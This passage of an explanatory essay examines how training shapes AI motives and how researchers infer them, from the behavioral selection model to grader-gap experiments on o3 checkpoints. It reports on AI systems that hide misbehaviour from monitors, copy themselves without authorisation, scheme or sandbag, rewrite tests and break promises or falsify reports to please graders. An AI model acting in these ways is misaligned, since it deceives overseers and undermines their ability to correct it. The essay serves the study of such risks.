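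This overlooks the feedback within training. If a model fools its grader, the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the trick. Retraining can also backfire. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised misbehaviour visible in models' reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Concealment can spread in training because it scores better, even without an earlier selfish motive. This answers Boudry and Friederich's objection that a model would hide its selfishness from breeders only if it was already selfish.

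Human control over copying may not last either. *Reply to Boudry* cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which usefulness to humans helps AI systems survive as long as they depend on people to restore them after damage and people favour the helpful ones. But AI systems may learn to do without human help, and people may leave favouring helpful systems to others, since everyone shares the benefit.

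Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating ones. But he thinks other AI systems would help contain them, as antivirus software contains computer viruses.

### Preferences without a life to protect

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that current AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". They absorb human values from text and from people's feedback, but have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. His argument rests on a difference between animals and language models. An animal dies unless it keeps finding food and repairing itself, so natural selection gave animals inner signals that stand in for survival, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A language model does not maintain itself, and if the power fails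 it stops. *Instrumental succession* similarly warns against assuming that advanced AI will behave like an evolved organism.

This is a good reason not to expect hunger or an instinct for status in a language model. But training alone can produce a motive. The CoinRun agent had no body to protect, yet it learned to run to the end of the level. A learned preference could do as much harm as an innate one if it led a capable system to pursue the wrong goal.

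Heylighen takes AI models' flattery as a sign that people have selected the models to be submissive, while Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a sign that training has given the models a misdirected drive. Flattery fits both explanations, so we can't use it to decide between them.

### Five differences and what they do to the inference

Before a language model is trained with rewards, it learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, a stage that evolution did not have. This early training makes it easier to guess which motives a model might have, because the text is full of human motives and later rewards can strengthen or weaken patterns the model has already learned. But it also makes it harder to establish that a model has any particular motive. If a model is given a story about a rogue AI to continue and threatens someone, it may be pursuing a goal or just continuing the story. And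 if a motive came from the text, knowing what the model was rewarded for will not explain it.

Gradient descent estimates whether a small increase or decrease in each adjustable value in the network would improve the score. Natural selection acts only on how many offspring a whole organism leaves, so a slightly harmful gene can spread by luck or because it sits next to a useful one. Training leaves less room for such accidents, which makes it easier to rule out motives that would have lost reward. This advantage is smaller in reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a single score at the end may reinforce useless steps along with useful ones. Even perfect feedback cannot distinguish between motives that always earn the same reward, as in CoinRun.

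Developers also choose the rewards and can revise them. They can read the reward rule instead of reconstructing it from fossils, and they can add cases that separate two motives, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of levels. Both make it easier to infer a model's goals, but revising the rewards makes it harder, because a model may keep traces of several reward schemes and their order affects what it learns. In Brennan and colleagues' model, agents learn from human rewards when to put a rule of conduct before a task, but later training that rewards only the task can undo this. Developers may also misjudge what they are rewarding, as they did when they unintentionally rewarded flattery.

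Training lasts only weeks or months, but gradient descent changes a network much more efficiently than mutation changes a species, so time is a poor measure of what training can produce. This weakens Boudry's reassuring argument that, without deliberate programming, a drive for self-preservation or dominance would need thousands of generations of blind selection. Short training mostly makes motives harder to infer, because reverse engineering works best when selection has had time to find a good solution. A model may have only a rough substitute that further training would have corrected.

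Finally, developers can train the same network again with one reward changed and compare the results, but nobody can rerun human evolution with one selection pressure removed. This makes it much easier to find out what produced a motive in an AI than in a human, although the largest training runs cost too much to repeat often.

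## How are an AI's motives predicted from its training?

Developers can seldom repeat a large training run, so they would like to predict a model's motives beforehand from its training tasks and rewards. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describe a general way to do this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025).

### Patterns that gain influence

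In this model, a cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that affects what the AI does, such as one that makes a robot reach for litter whenever its camera shows some nearby. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it. Researchers could estimate this by disabling the pattern, for example by setting part of the network to zero, and measuring how much the probabilities of different actions change. When picking up litter earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network led to it, so the litter pattern gains influence. Mallen and Shlegeris expect an AI to end up with patterns that cause the behaviour training selects for.

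In the model's terms, an AI has a "motivation" to seek X if one of its patterns favours whichever actions the AI expects to lead to X. X can be world domination or just a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word only to describe how inputs lead to outputs, and do not claim that the network contains a separate part for each motivation or belief. An AI could therefore have a motivation in their sense without having a motive, which is an internal state. They acknowledge that their definition can fit any behaviour, since one can always say that an AI sought to do exactly what it did. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, still thinks the vocabulary could help researchers build a better science of AI behaviour.

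### An agent that writes code

Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is an agent that learns to write programs. Its reward in each training episode is the points it earns for the tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate the work. Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram in which the agent's actions affect the test results and the reward model's score, which determine the reward. The reward strengthens the patterns behind those actions, and so determines which patterns have influence after deployment. That influence affects the world in the long run.

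Any motive an agent might have can be placed on this diagram. To predict whether training will favour a motive, one asks whether an agent that pursued it competently would also raise its own reward. One can often answer this without working out exactly what the agent would do. Suppose an agent wanted to fill the world with paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal. It could make more of them if it had influence after deployment, so it would have a reason to earn a high reward during training.

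An agent might want a large number in the log file where the computer records its reward. It is harder to predict whether training will favour this motive, because that depends on what the agent can do. If the best way to raise the number is to pass the tests, training will favour this motive too. But if the agent can edit the log, it will do that instead, and its real reward will not rise.

Suppose there are 100 tasks with one test each, and five of the tests are faulty, so correct code fails them. An agent that wants to write the code its users need will pass 95 tests. An agent with any of several other motives would pass all 100.

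| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Likely behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| To write the code its users need | 95 | Goes on writing it |
| High reward | 100 | Does what it thinks a grader would reward |
| Paperclips in the long run | 100 | Tries to gain power when it safely can |
| To pass whatever test is in front of it | 100 | Hard to predict, perhaps much the same as in training |

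So the motive the developers intended is not the one that earns the most reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this to be common, because it is hard to write a reward that exactly matches the developers' intentions, and think it will get harder as companies train AI on more difficult tasks.

### Motives that earn the highest reward

Mallen and Shlegeris call an agent a fitness-seeker if it wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. Reward-seekers are one example, and influence-seekers, which want influence after deployment for its own sake, are another. Developers could tell these two apart with what some call an honest test, credibly offering the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept the offer, even knowing that the developers would then try to remove the tendency, while an influence-seeker would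 turn it down to avoid discovery. Mallen and Shlegeris think fitness-seekers are easier to control than some other misaligned agents, because they will probably keep responding to the incentives around them.

A schemer wants something, such as more paperclips, that it can help bring about by being selected. Almost any long-term goal can produce scheming, since power is useful for nearly all of them. But scheming does not always earn the highest reward. A schemer might not be selected if it copies itself to an outside computer or deliberately does poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a trap for a real chance to seize power, and the developers would then retrain it. A schemer's goal can vary with the situation. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to remain harmless in others, though it rarely schemes.

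An agent could also earn the highest reward through a mixture of narrow drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. Each drive only needs to earn reward on the tasks where it operates, so the mixture can include habits and fixed rules as well as goals. Anthropic researchers produced a model that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. A kludge is at a disadvantage on an unfamiliar task for which it has no suitable drive. If the agent knows what would earn reward there, training will strengthen a more general motive, such as reward-seeking. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each may be enough.

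Developers can try to make the intended motive more competitive by improving the reward or by changing the instructions. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions permit behaviour that the reward encourages anyway, such as passing a faulty test by any means, so a model no longer loses reward by following instructions. However, Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that researchers cannot yet tell in advance which motive this will strengthen. They hope it will be instruction-following, but it might be reward-seeking confined to certain kinds of task. Developers can also reward the agent's methods instead of its results, so that it has less reason to care about results. In Mallen and Shlegeris's model, this does nothing to discourage schemers, who would use the approved methods to get deployed.

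Training can also change what a model believes instead of what it wants. An agent that loses points for failing a faulty test might start to want to pass tests, or it might conclude that its developers wanted the test passed at any cost. Error management theory leaves a similar ambiguity, since a man's actions may not show what he believes. With an AI, developers could investigate by convincing the agent that they do not want code written just to pass a faulty test, then seeing whether it stops writing it.

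### What decides between them

Mallen and Shlegeris add "implicit priors", a catch-all term for the influences that make one motive more likely than another when both earn the same reward. They compare this to Bayes' theorem. If reward-seeking starts out four times as probable as scheming and both earn the same reward, reward-seeking is still four times as probable after training.

Pretraining influences an AI's motives. Current models still behave much as they did before reinforcement learning, partly because during that training they never try some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives in general, since training can reward or penalize only the motives that a model explores.

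Simplicity may favour fitness-seeking and scheming, because one general motive might take up less of the network than many narrow ones. The number of possible goals favours scheming over fitness-seeking, since a huge variety of long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme. Speed works against scheming, because an agent that wants paperclips has to work out that pursuing reward will help it get them, which takes longer than simply wanting reward, and a narrow habit is faster than either. A schemer that does nothing in training except pursue reward might also gradually lose its other aims through disuse and become a reward-seeker. The intended motive could have an early advantage if pretraining on human writing and the developers' own description of good conduct make it especially prominent.

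These influences favour different motives, and nobody knows how strong each one is, so the model is open to the complaint about just-so stories. A theorist can cite simplicity if a trained agent turns out to seek reward, or speed if it turns out to have a mixture of habits. The complaint is justified against anyone who infers one particular motive from high reward alone. It is less damaging to the model as a whole, because a theorist can write down the rewards and the assumed priors before training begins, and developers can then run tests in which the motives lead to different behaviour. The model also rules out some outcomes, since a motive that regularly reduces an agent's reward should not remain dominant if the agent has tried a more rewarding alternative many times.

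### Testing, reflection and culture

Developers test a model before deploying it and retrain it if they dislike the results, a step the simple diagram leaves out. A good test could expose a strict reward-seeker, making it less likely to reach deployment than its reward suggests. This extra selection favours the intended motive if the tests are good, but poor tests favour schemers that can pass them. Developers who train a model against their own tests may also teach it to recognise when it is being tested. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

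The order of events can also matter. An agent that gets caught cheating a few times early may never cheat again, and so never discover a subtler method that would have earned more reward. The rewards alone are not enough to predict this, because what the agent learns at each step depends on what it has already learned. Mallen and Shlegeris say that their model will not be very helpful if most motives form this way. They also doubt that it would apply if large numbers of advanced AI systems designed their successors in detail.

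Mallen acknowledged in May 2026 that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motives. A system that thinks about what it wants can arrive at aims that no reward favoured. Mallen also thinks that culture, rather than selection in the ancestral environment, explains a great deal of human motivation, and expects the same of AI systems once they can develop something like a culture. For example, if every copy of a deployed model can read from and write to a shared memory, ideas could spread between copies without further training. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that this kind of selection among ideas helps explain why the chatbot Grok adopted a persona called MechaHitler.

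### How fast a trait spreads

The behavioral selection model describes which patterns training favours, but not how quickly they spread. Biologists often model the spread of genes with the replicator equation, which takes only a few lines to derive.

Let p be the share of a model's attempts that show some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of r₁ and attempts without it earn r₀, so the trait's advantage is a = r₁ − r₀. The average over all attempts is p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀. Suppose that each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to the difference between its reward and this average, and let k set the speed. Then

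dp/dt = k p [r₁ − p r₁ − (1 − p) r₀]

The part in square brackets simplifies to (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), or (1 − p) a, so

dp/dt = k p (1 − p) a

The trait spreads slowly at first because few attempts show it, and slowly at the end because few attempts lack it. Dividing both sides of the equation by p (1 − p) shows that the log-odds of the trait, ln[p/(1 − p)], rise at a constant rate of k a. The log-odds are about −4.6 at a share of 1% and 0 at a share of one half. If k a is 0.1 per update, the trait takes about 46 updates to get from 1% to half, and another 46 to get from half to 99%. A trait that starts at one in a million needs only about three times as long to reach half as one that starts at 1%, but a trait that starts at zero never appears.

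AI training may be much harder on rare traits than this equation implies. In a population, every carrier of a gene can pass it on. In a network, training adjusts values that all the attempts share, and if few attempts show the trait, few of them push those values in its favour. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update changes the log-odds in proportion to how much a small change in them would raise the average reward. That comes to k p (1 − p) a instead of k a. With k a still at 0.1, these are the numbers of updates needed to reach a share of one half:

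| Starting share | Replicator equation | Simplest reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 133 |
| 1% | 46 | 1,082 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 10,128 |

Many practical algorithms rescale rewards in ways that can put them between the two columns. Even so, a prediction about an AI's motives depends heavily on how common each pattern is before reinforcement learning begins. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts changes in a model's behaviour from both each pattern's initial frequency and its selective advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which an early lead can grow.

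### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

The replicator equation treats a trait's advantage as fixed, but AI models get better at what they practise. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model that allows for this, which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research produced in early 2026. The toy model divides an AI's attempts at a task into those in which the AI reasons about how to get reward and those in which it simply does the task. Either approach can eventually earn full reward. In the extreme case, an AI could memorise the right action for every task without any concept of reward.

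The outcome depends on three quantities. The skill gap is how much more reward the model earns when it reasons about reward than when it doesn't. Learnability is how quickly the model improves at each approach, and it improves faster at the approach it uses more. Transfer is how much a change in the model's skill, or in how often it reasons about reward, carries over from one task to others.

On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it has an advantage at the start and the model is slow to learn the task directly. It can also win without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it quickly enough. The replicator equation illustrates the first case. Suppose reward-seeking starts at a 1% share and earns 0.2 more than the direct approach, but the model steadily closes the gap over 20 updates by getting better at the task directly. The average gap is 0.1, so with k = 1 the log-odds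 of reward-seeking rise by 0.1 × 20 = 2, and its share levels off at about 7%. If closing the gap takes 60 updates, the log-odds rise by 6 and the share reaches 80%.

Now suppose the model trains on many such tasks at once, and strengthening reward-seeking on one task strengthens it a tenth as much on each of the others. Reward-seeking then spreads 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as fast with ten tasks, and 2.9 times as fast with 20. If direct skills do not transfer between tasks, they still take 20 updates to close the gap, and reward-seeking ends up at 31% with ten tasks and 77% with 20. If direct skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, they close the gap sooner by the same factor, and reward-seeking ends up at 7% however many tasks there are.

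The case for expecting varied training to produce reward-seeking depends largely on how well reward-seeking transfers between tasks. It plausibly transfers well, because a model can try to predict what the grader will reward on any task, while a trick for one kind of test may be useless on another. In the simulations for *Physics of RL*, where the tasks differed from one another, reward-seeking increased with variety if it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

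In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to win. The boundary was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplied the required variety by about the same factor. This resembles the right-hand column of the table above, where a tenfold drop multiplies the number of updates by roughly ten, rather than the replicator column, where it adds only about 23 updates.

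Transfer can also spread a trait to tasks where it lowers reward. Suppose reward-seeking has an advantage of 0.2 in coding but a disadvantage of 0.05 in letter-writing, and half of any change on one task carries over to the other. With k = 1, its log-odds in letter-writing initially rise by −0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 per update. Someone who knew only the rewards for letter-writing would predict a fall. Reverse engineering a model's motives from the rewards on a single task can therefore fail even when those rewards are known exactly.

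Puria describes how transfer might cause a change to training to backfire. Developers could remove information about graders from the training text, hoping to discourage models from pursuing scores. At present, models that seek high scores tend to follow automated graders to the letter, but are somewhat better at working out what people really want. A model that knew less about automated graders might associate the literal habit less closely with them and start treating people the same way. Puria does not think this is the most likely result, but offers it as an example of what can go wrong when developers make changes blindly.

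The toy model is more a source of hypotheses than a forecast. It assumes that a model that reasons about reward gains nothing from improving its direct skill at a task, which its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". A model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to be able to write the code. In a comment on the post, one reader argued that if reward-seeking depends on direct skill, a model may do better to improve that skill than to think about the grader. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic is useful on many tasks but is not reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour general strategies without favouring reward-seeking.

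The author thinks testing the assumptions on existing large training runs would be "hopelessly difficult", and proposes experiments with simpler models in which researchers control or measure the skill gap and transfer. The evidence from real models is mixed. Later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the same effect in Olmo 3, an openly available model.

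### Measuring what drives a trait

To replace invented numbers with measured ones, researchers have to work out which parts of training make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures on a trait, so researchers can test arguments they had previously made only in words. The team verified it on a range of models and reinforcement learning set-ups.

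Even a trait's advantage is easy to measure wrongly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one, and reasons about the grader in 80 of the easy attempts and 20 of the hard ones. Every easy attempt succeeds and every hard one fails, whether or not the model reasons about the grader, so this trait has no advantage on either task. But when the two tasks are combined, attempts with this reasoning succeed 80% of the time and attempts without it succeed 20% of the time, so the trait appears to have an advantage of 0.6.

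Many training algorithms compare an attempt only with other attempts at the same task. These algorithms would not favour reasoning about the grader, because, in terms of the Price equation, that trait and the reward covary between tasks but not within them. A developer who overlooked this might rewrite the reward to discourage such reasoning, even though the reward had never encouraged it.

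## Have predictions about AI motives come true?

Researchers published forecasts about AI motives before any system was capable enough to test them on. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra considered a model trained on human ratings of its work across many kinds of task. Raters make mistakes, so a model that sometimes deceives them can score higher than one that is always honest. Cotra expected a capable model to learn to "play the training game", which means working out what will score well and doing that. If Cotra was right, a model should increasingly act on its beliefs about what earns a high score as training goes on, even against its developers' wishes.

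Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examined models that play along in training to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability of getting such a model at roughly 25%, assuming that developers used standard methods and that the model had goals and was sophisticated enough to scheme. A schemer should behave just like Cotra's model until it thinks the grader's judgement no longer matters to its plans.

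In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner instead expected capable agents to care about reward weakly, if at all. Turner argued that reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations came before it, and that this process doesn't require the network to want reward or even to have the concept. If Turner is right, a trained model should keep acting on the habits and goals that training strengthened, and new beliefs about the grader should have little effect on its behavior.

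None of the three predicted how strongly a model's behaviour would depend on its beliefs about the grader, so an experiment can confirm only the direction of their forecasts.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders and observed whether the models' behaviour changed too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simplest, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so its attempt to please a grader would look like loyalty to the user.

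The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, about a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to a certain style of code. They used about 4,600 for each version of the world. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that knowledge, so a model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

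Teaching a model a single belief would still leave its motive unclear. If a model learns that the grader likes single quotation marks and begins to use them, it may be trying to please users, having assumed that they like them too. The researchers saw models make such inferences. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

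To prevent this, they gave the grader an opponent. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers some feature f, while another party D, such as the users or the developer, prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

R is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature. Suppose f is breaking a promise in order to finish a task, and D is OpenAI's leadership. Models with different motives would then behave as follows.

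| What drives the model | Copy 1: grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Copy 2: grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Breaks the promise | Keeps it | Positive |
| The leadership's wishes | Keeps the promise | Breaks it | Negative |
| A habit of honesty | Keeps the promise | Keeps it | Zero |
| A habit of finishing tasks | Breaks the promise | Breaks it | Zero |

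In an ordinary test of honesty, the grader and the leadership both want the truth. A model that seeks the grader's approval, one that is loyal to its developers and one that is honest by habit will all pass. More tests of the same kind would not tell them apart, just as more levels with the coin on the right would not have shown what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. The two copies face a situation that is rare in training and testing, in which pleasing the grader means going against the developer.

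### Checking the method on known motives

The method is useful only if the gap reflects what a model is trying to do. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model published by OpenAI, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to serve its party in tasks where the parties wanted different things, and kept only the attempts that did so. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing the party appeared to be the model's own aim, and trained the model on the rewritten attempts.

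On short Python problems, the measurement identified the right party for all three models. When the grader-pleasing model had to choose between the grader and the users, the grader gap was 81 percentage points. But on the three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers explain that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they trained it, and that their training moved it towards users, but not far enough. The measurements do show a shift towards users. The gap is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of the same model than for deciding whom a single model serves.

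Two more models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, provided a better check because another group, Redwood Research, had trained them. Redwood had rewarded both for passing tests on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by rewriting the tests. Højmark and colleagues predicted that this cheating would go with a larger grader gap. On one feature of coding style, the average gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, but Redwood already had the impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The fictional documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models seem to have learned a broader interest in what graders want as well as the trick itself.

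### What the o3 checkpoints did

The researchers then used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They chose three questions of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They trained two copies of each checkpoint for every combination of a style question and one of the six possible pairs of the grader, users, leadership and European law, which made 36 copies per checkpoint.

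Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was paired with. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority it read about. This is weaker evidence against the possibility that later checkpoints had just learned the documents better, because a model that cares equally about users and leadership will show no gap between them however well it knows their wishes. Højmark and colleagues examined that explanation separately, along with the later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found that neither accounted for the rise. The rise was clear for short Python problems but weak and uneven for longer programming exercises.

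The researchers repeated the experiment with honesty because the use of quotation marks is harmless. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot complete its coding task without it. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
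|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model would be penalized unless it falsified a report to a regulator.

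The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks hardly changed that rate, perhaps because it already believed this. The copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, although it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only that copy would have judged the model reliably honest.

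A more innocent reading is that the model was trying to do what its developers want but was mistaken about what that is. Companies build their own graders, so a model might treat the grader as better evidence of its developers' wishes than anything their leaders announce. At least one transcript counts against this reading. In it, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests and mark an unfinished task as failed, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and went ahead. The researchers say they picked their transcripts for illustration, so these do not show how often the model reasoned this way.

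### How the forecasts look now

The o3 results fit Cotra's forecast. The model's behaviour followed its beliefs about the grader, even against its developers' stated wishes, and this tendency grew with more training. The prediction was not very risky, though, because researchers had already noticed that checkpoints from this run reasoned about graders more and more as training went on. The evidence also comes from one training run of one model, on mostly short tasks, before the safety training that a released model would normally receive.

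Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from another company, Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5 reasons about graders without putting it into words, and does so more as training continues. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The changes were mostly in style and presentation, so they do not show that the model would have done anything harmful to please a grader.

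Turner's forecast was less accurate for the late o3 checkpoint, whose honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, than for the early checkpoint. These results don't contradict Turner's argument that reward does not automatically become a system's goal. Højmark and colleagues build that argument into their definition, which counts a model as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior.

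Carlsmith's forecast remains largely untested. A model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it in order to gain influence later will both produce a positive grader gap, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish between them. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that another model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. A schemer would have to consider this, but a model trying to protect good values might also do so.

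### The attempt with Olmo 3

In December 2026 a researcher who writes as vigji tried to replicate the o3 result in Olmo 3 for a project in an AI safety course. Olmo 3's developers have published thorough documentation and checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. As in the original experiment, vigji used fictional documents to teach the model what its grader liked and what another authority liked, but the effect did not appear.

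Olmo 3 was in one respect a harder test of the hypothesis than o3, because nobody had picked it for reasoning about graders. If reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks always produced reward-seeking, Olmo 3 should have shown it.

But the two models differ in ways that might explain the result. Olmo 3's developers probably used far less reinforcement learning than OpenAI did for o3, and the o3 result suggests that a little is not enough, as one would expect from the replicator equation for a trait that starts out rare. Olmo 3 had also already received other training, including on examples that strengthened its safety-related values, whereas the o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training. The retraining methods may matter too. Højmark and colleagues retrained the whole of each o3 checkpoint, while vigji published adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained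 without changing the original network. But Højmark and colleagues used adapters successfully with gpt-oss-120b, so this difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A missing effect is also harder to interpret than a positive one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. In some of their experiments, models could state the new beliefs when asked but did not recall them while working on a task. They warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model is not a reward-seeker or that the documents did not work. One could distinguish between these explanations by first training a version of Olmo 3 to please its grader and checking that the method detects it, as they did with gpt-oss-120b.

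The Olmo 3 result is therefore evidence against the simple forecast that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward, but only weak evidence against the forecast that enough of it will. The toy models of training allow for either outcome. Someone could test them by measuring the variety of tasks and the initial frequency of reward-seeking in a new training run, then predicting whether the model will come to seek reward. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition is partly an attempt to make such a test possible.

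### Predicting behaviour without knowing the motive

Developers can already predict some changes in a model's behavior fairly well. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied a stage of Olmo 3's training that uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. For each pair, they compared the model's internal activity on the two answers and measured how far the difference pointed in the direction associated with a particular value. From these measurements alone, they predicted how training would change the model's values. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.74, where 1 would mean they had ranked all the changes correctly.

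A value in Sun and colleagues' sense is not necessarily a motive. A model may give more cautious answers because it wants to prevent harm, because it expects a grader to prefer caution, or because cautious phrases have become a habit. If the training pairs favour caution, the method could predict more caution in all three cases.

The developers of Beam, a large model from Reflection, predicted its behaviour from the reward. They wanted Beam to decline factual questions it was likely to get wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, they gave it 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so Beam should answer when p is above 0.5 and decline when p is below. Error management theory uses the same kind of threshold, but here the developers set the value of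 each outcome themselves and did not have to guess it.

Beam rarely declined to answer at first, so the developers began by training it on replies, about two-thirds of which were examples of declining to answer. For the reinforcement learning, they dropped questions on which all of the model's attempts earned the same reward, because it would have learned nothing from them.

Thinking for longer tends to make models more likely to guess, and reinforcement learning reduced this tendency in Beam, as intended. Of the test questions that Beam declined after short thought, it answered 41% wrongly after long thought before the training, and 12% afterwards. Its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed about the same.

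A model that dislikes misleading people would behave this way, and so would a model that wants the half point. An earlier version of the reward gave more credit for confident correct answers than for hedged correct ones, and more for hedged wrong answers than for confident wrong ones. The judge inferred Beam's confidence from its wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. That looks more like an interest in points than in honesty, but training could also have strengthened the phrases that scored well without Beam thinking about points.

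Other changes surprised the developers. After they trained Beam on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated customer for missing information, it began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation, and they had to add penalties to stop this. They knew what they had rewarded in the customer tasks but had not foreseen that the habit would spread.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples that show why behaviour and motive need separate predictions. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. In a well-known case, an AI steering a boat in a racing game went round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. It was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward and so was not reward-seeking. Conversely, a language model might see that it could cheat on a test but solve the problem properly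 because it reasons that the grader would probably notice. This model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, and if it later concludes that the grader will not notice, it will cheat from the same motive.

A prediction that this model would keep solving problems properly would be correct for as long as the grader was good at catching cheating. That may be enough for everyday purposes. But a developer needs to know the model's motive before it enters a situation unlike any in which people have observed it, because a good record of predicting its behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence of what it will do in an unfamiliar one.

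### Training for traits that developers want

Developers also predict that a model rewarded for good conduct in some situations will acquire good motives and act on them elsewhere. Researchers had already found that misbehaviour learned in one area can spread to others. For example, models that learn to write insecure code can begin to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. OpenAI asked whether beneficial traits rewarded in one field, such as health, would spread just as widely.

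The company's researchers built realistic scenarios in health, science, education and other fields, and rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They then tested the models on more than 50 measures of good behaviour. The models did better on more than 80% of these than a model that had received the same amount of computation in ordinary training.

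Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiments with open models and their own scenarios, because OpenAI had not published its training data. With GPT-OSS-20B they got the same result. The model improved in fields that the training had not covered, did better on general tests of alignment, and held up better when prompted to take on a harmful character. The results were much weaker with two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their scenarios may not have been good enough for those models, or that the models already behaved well and had less room to improve. If the second explanation is right, the weak results are not evidence against the method.

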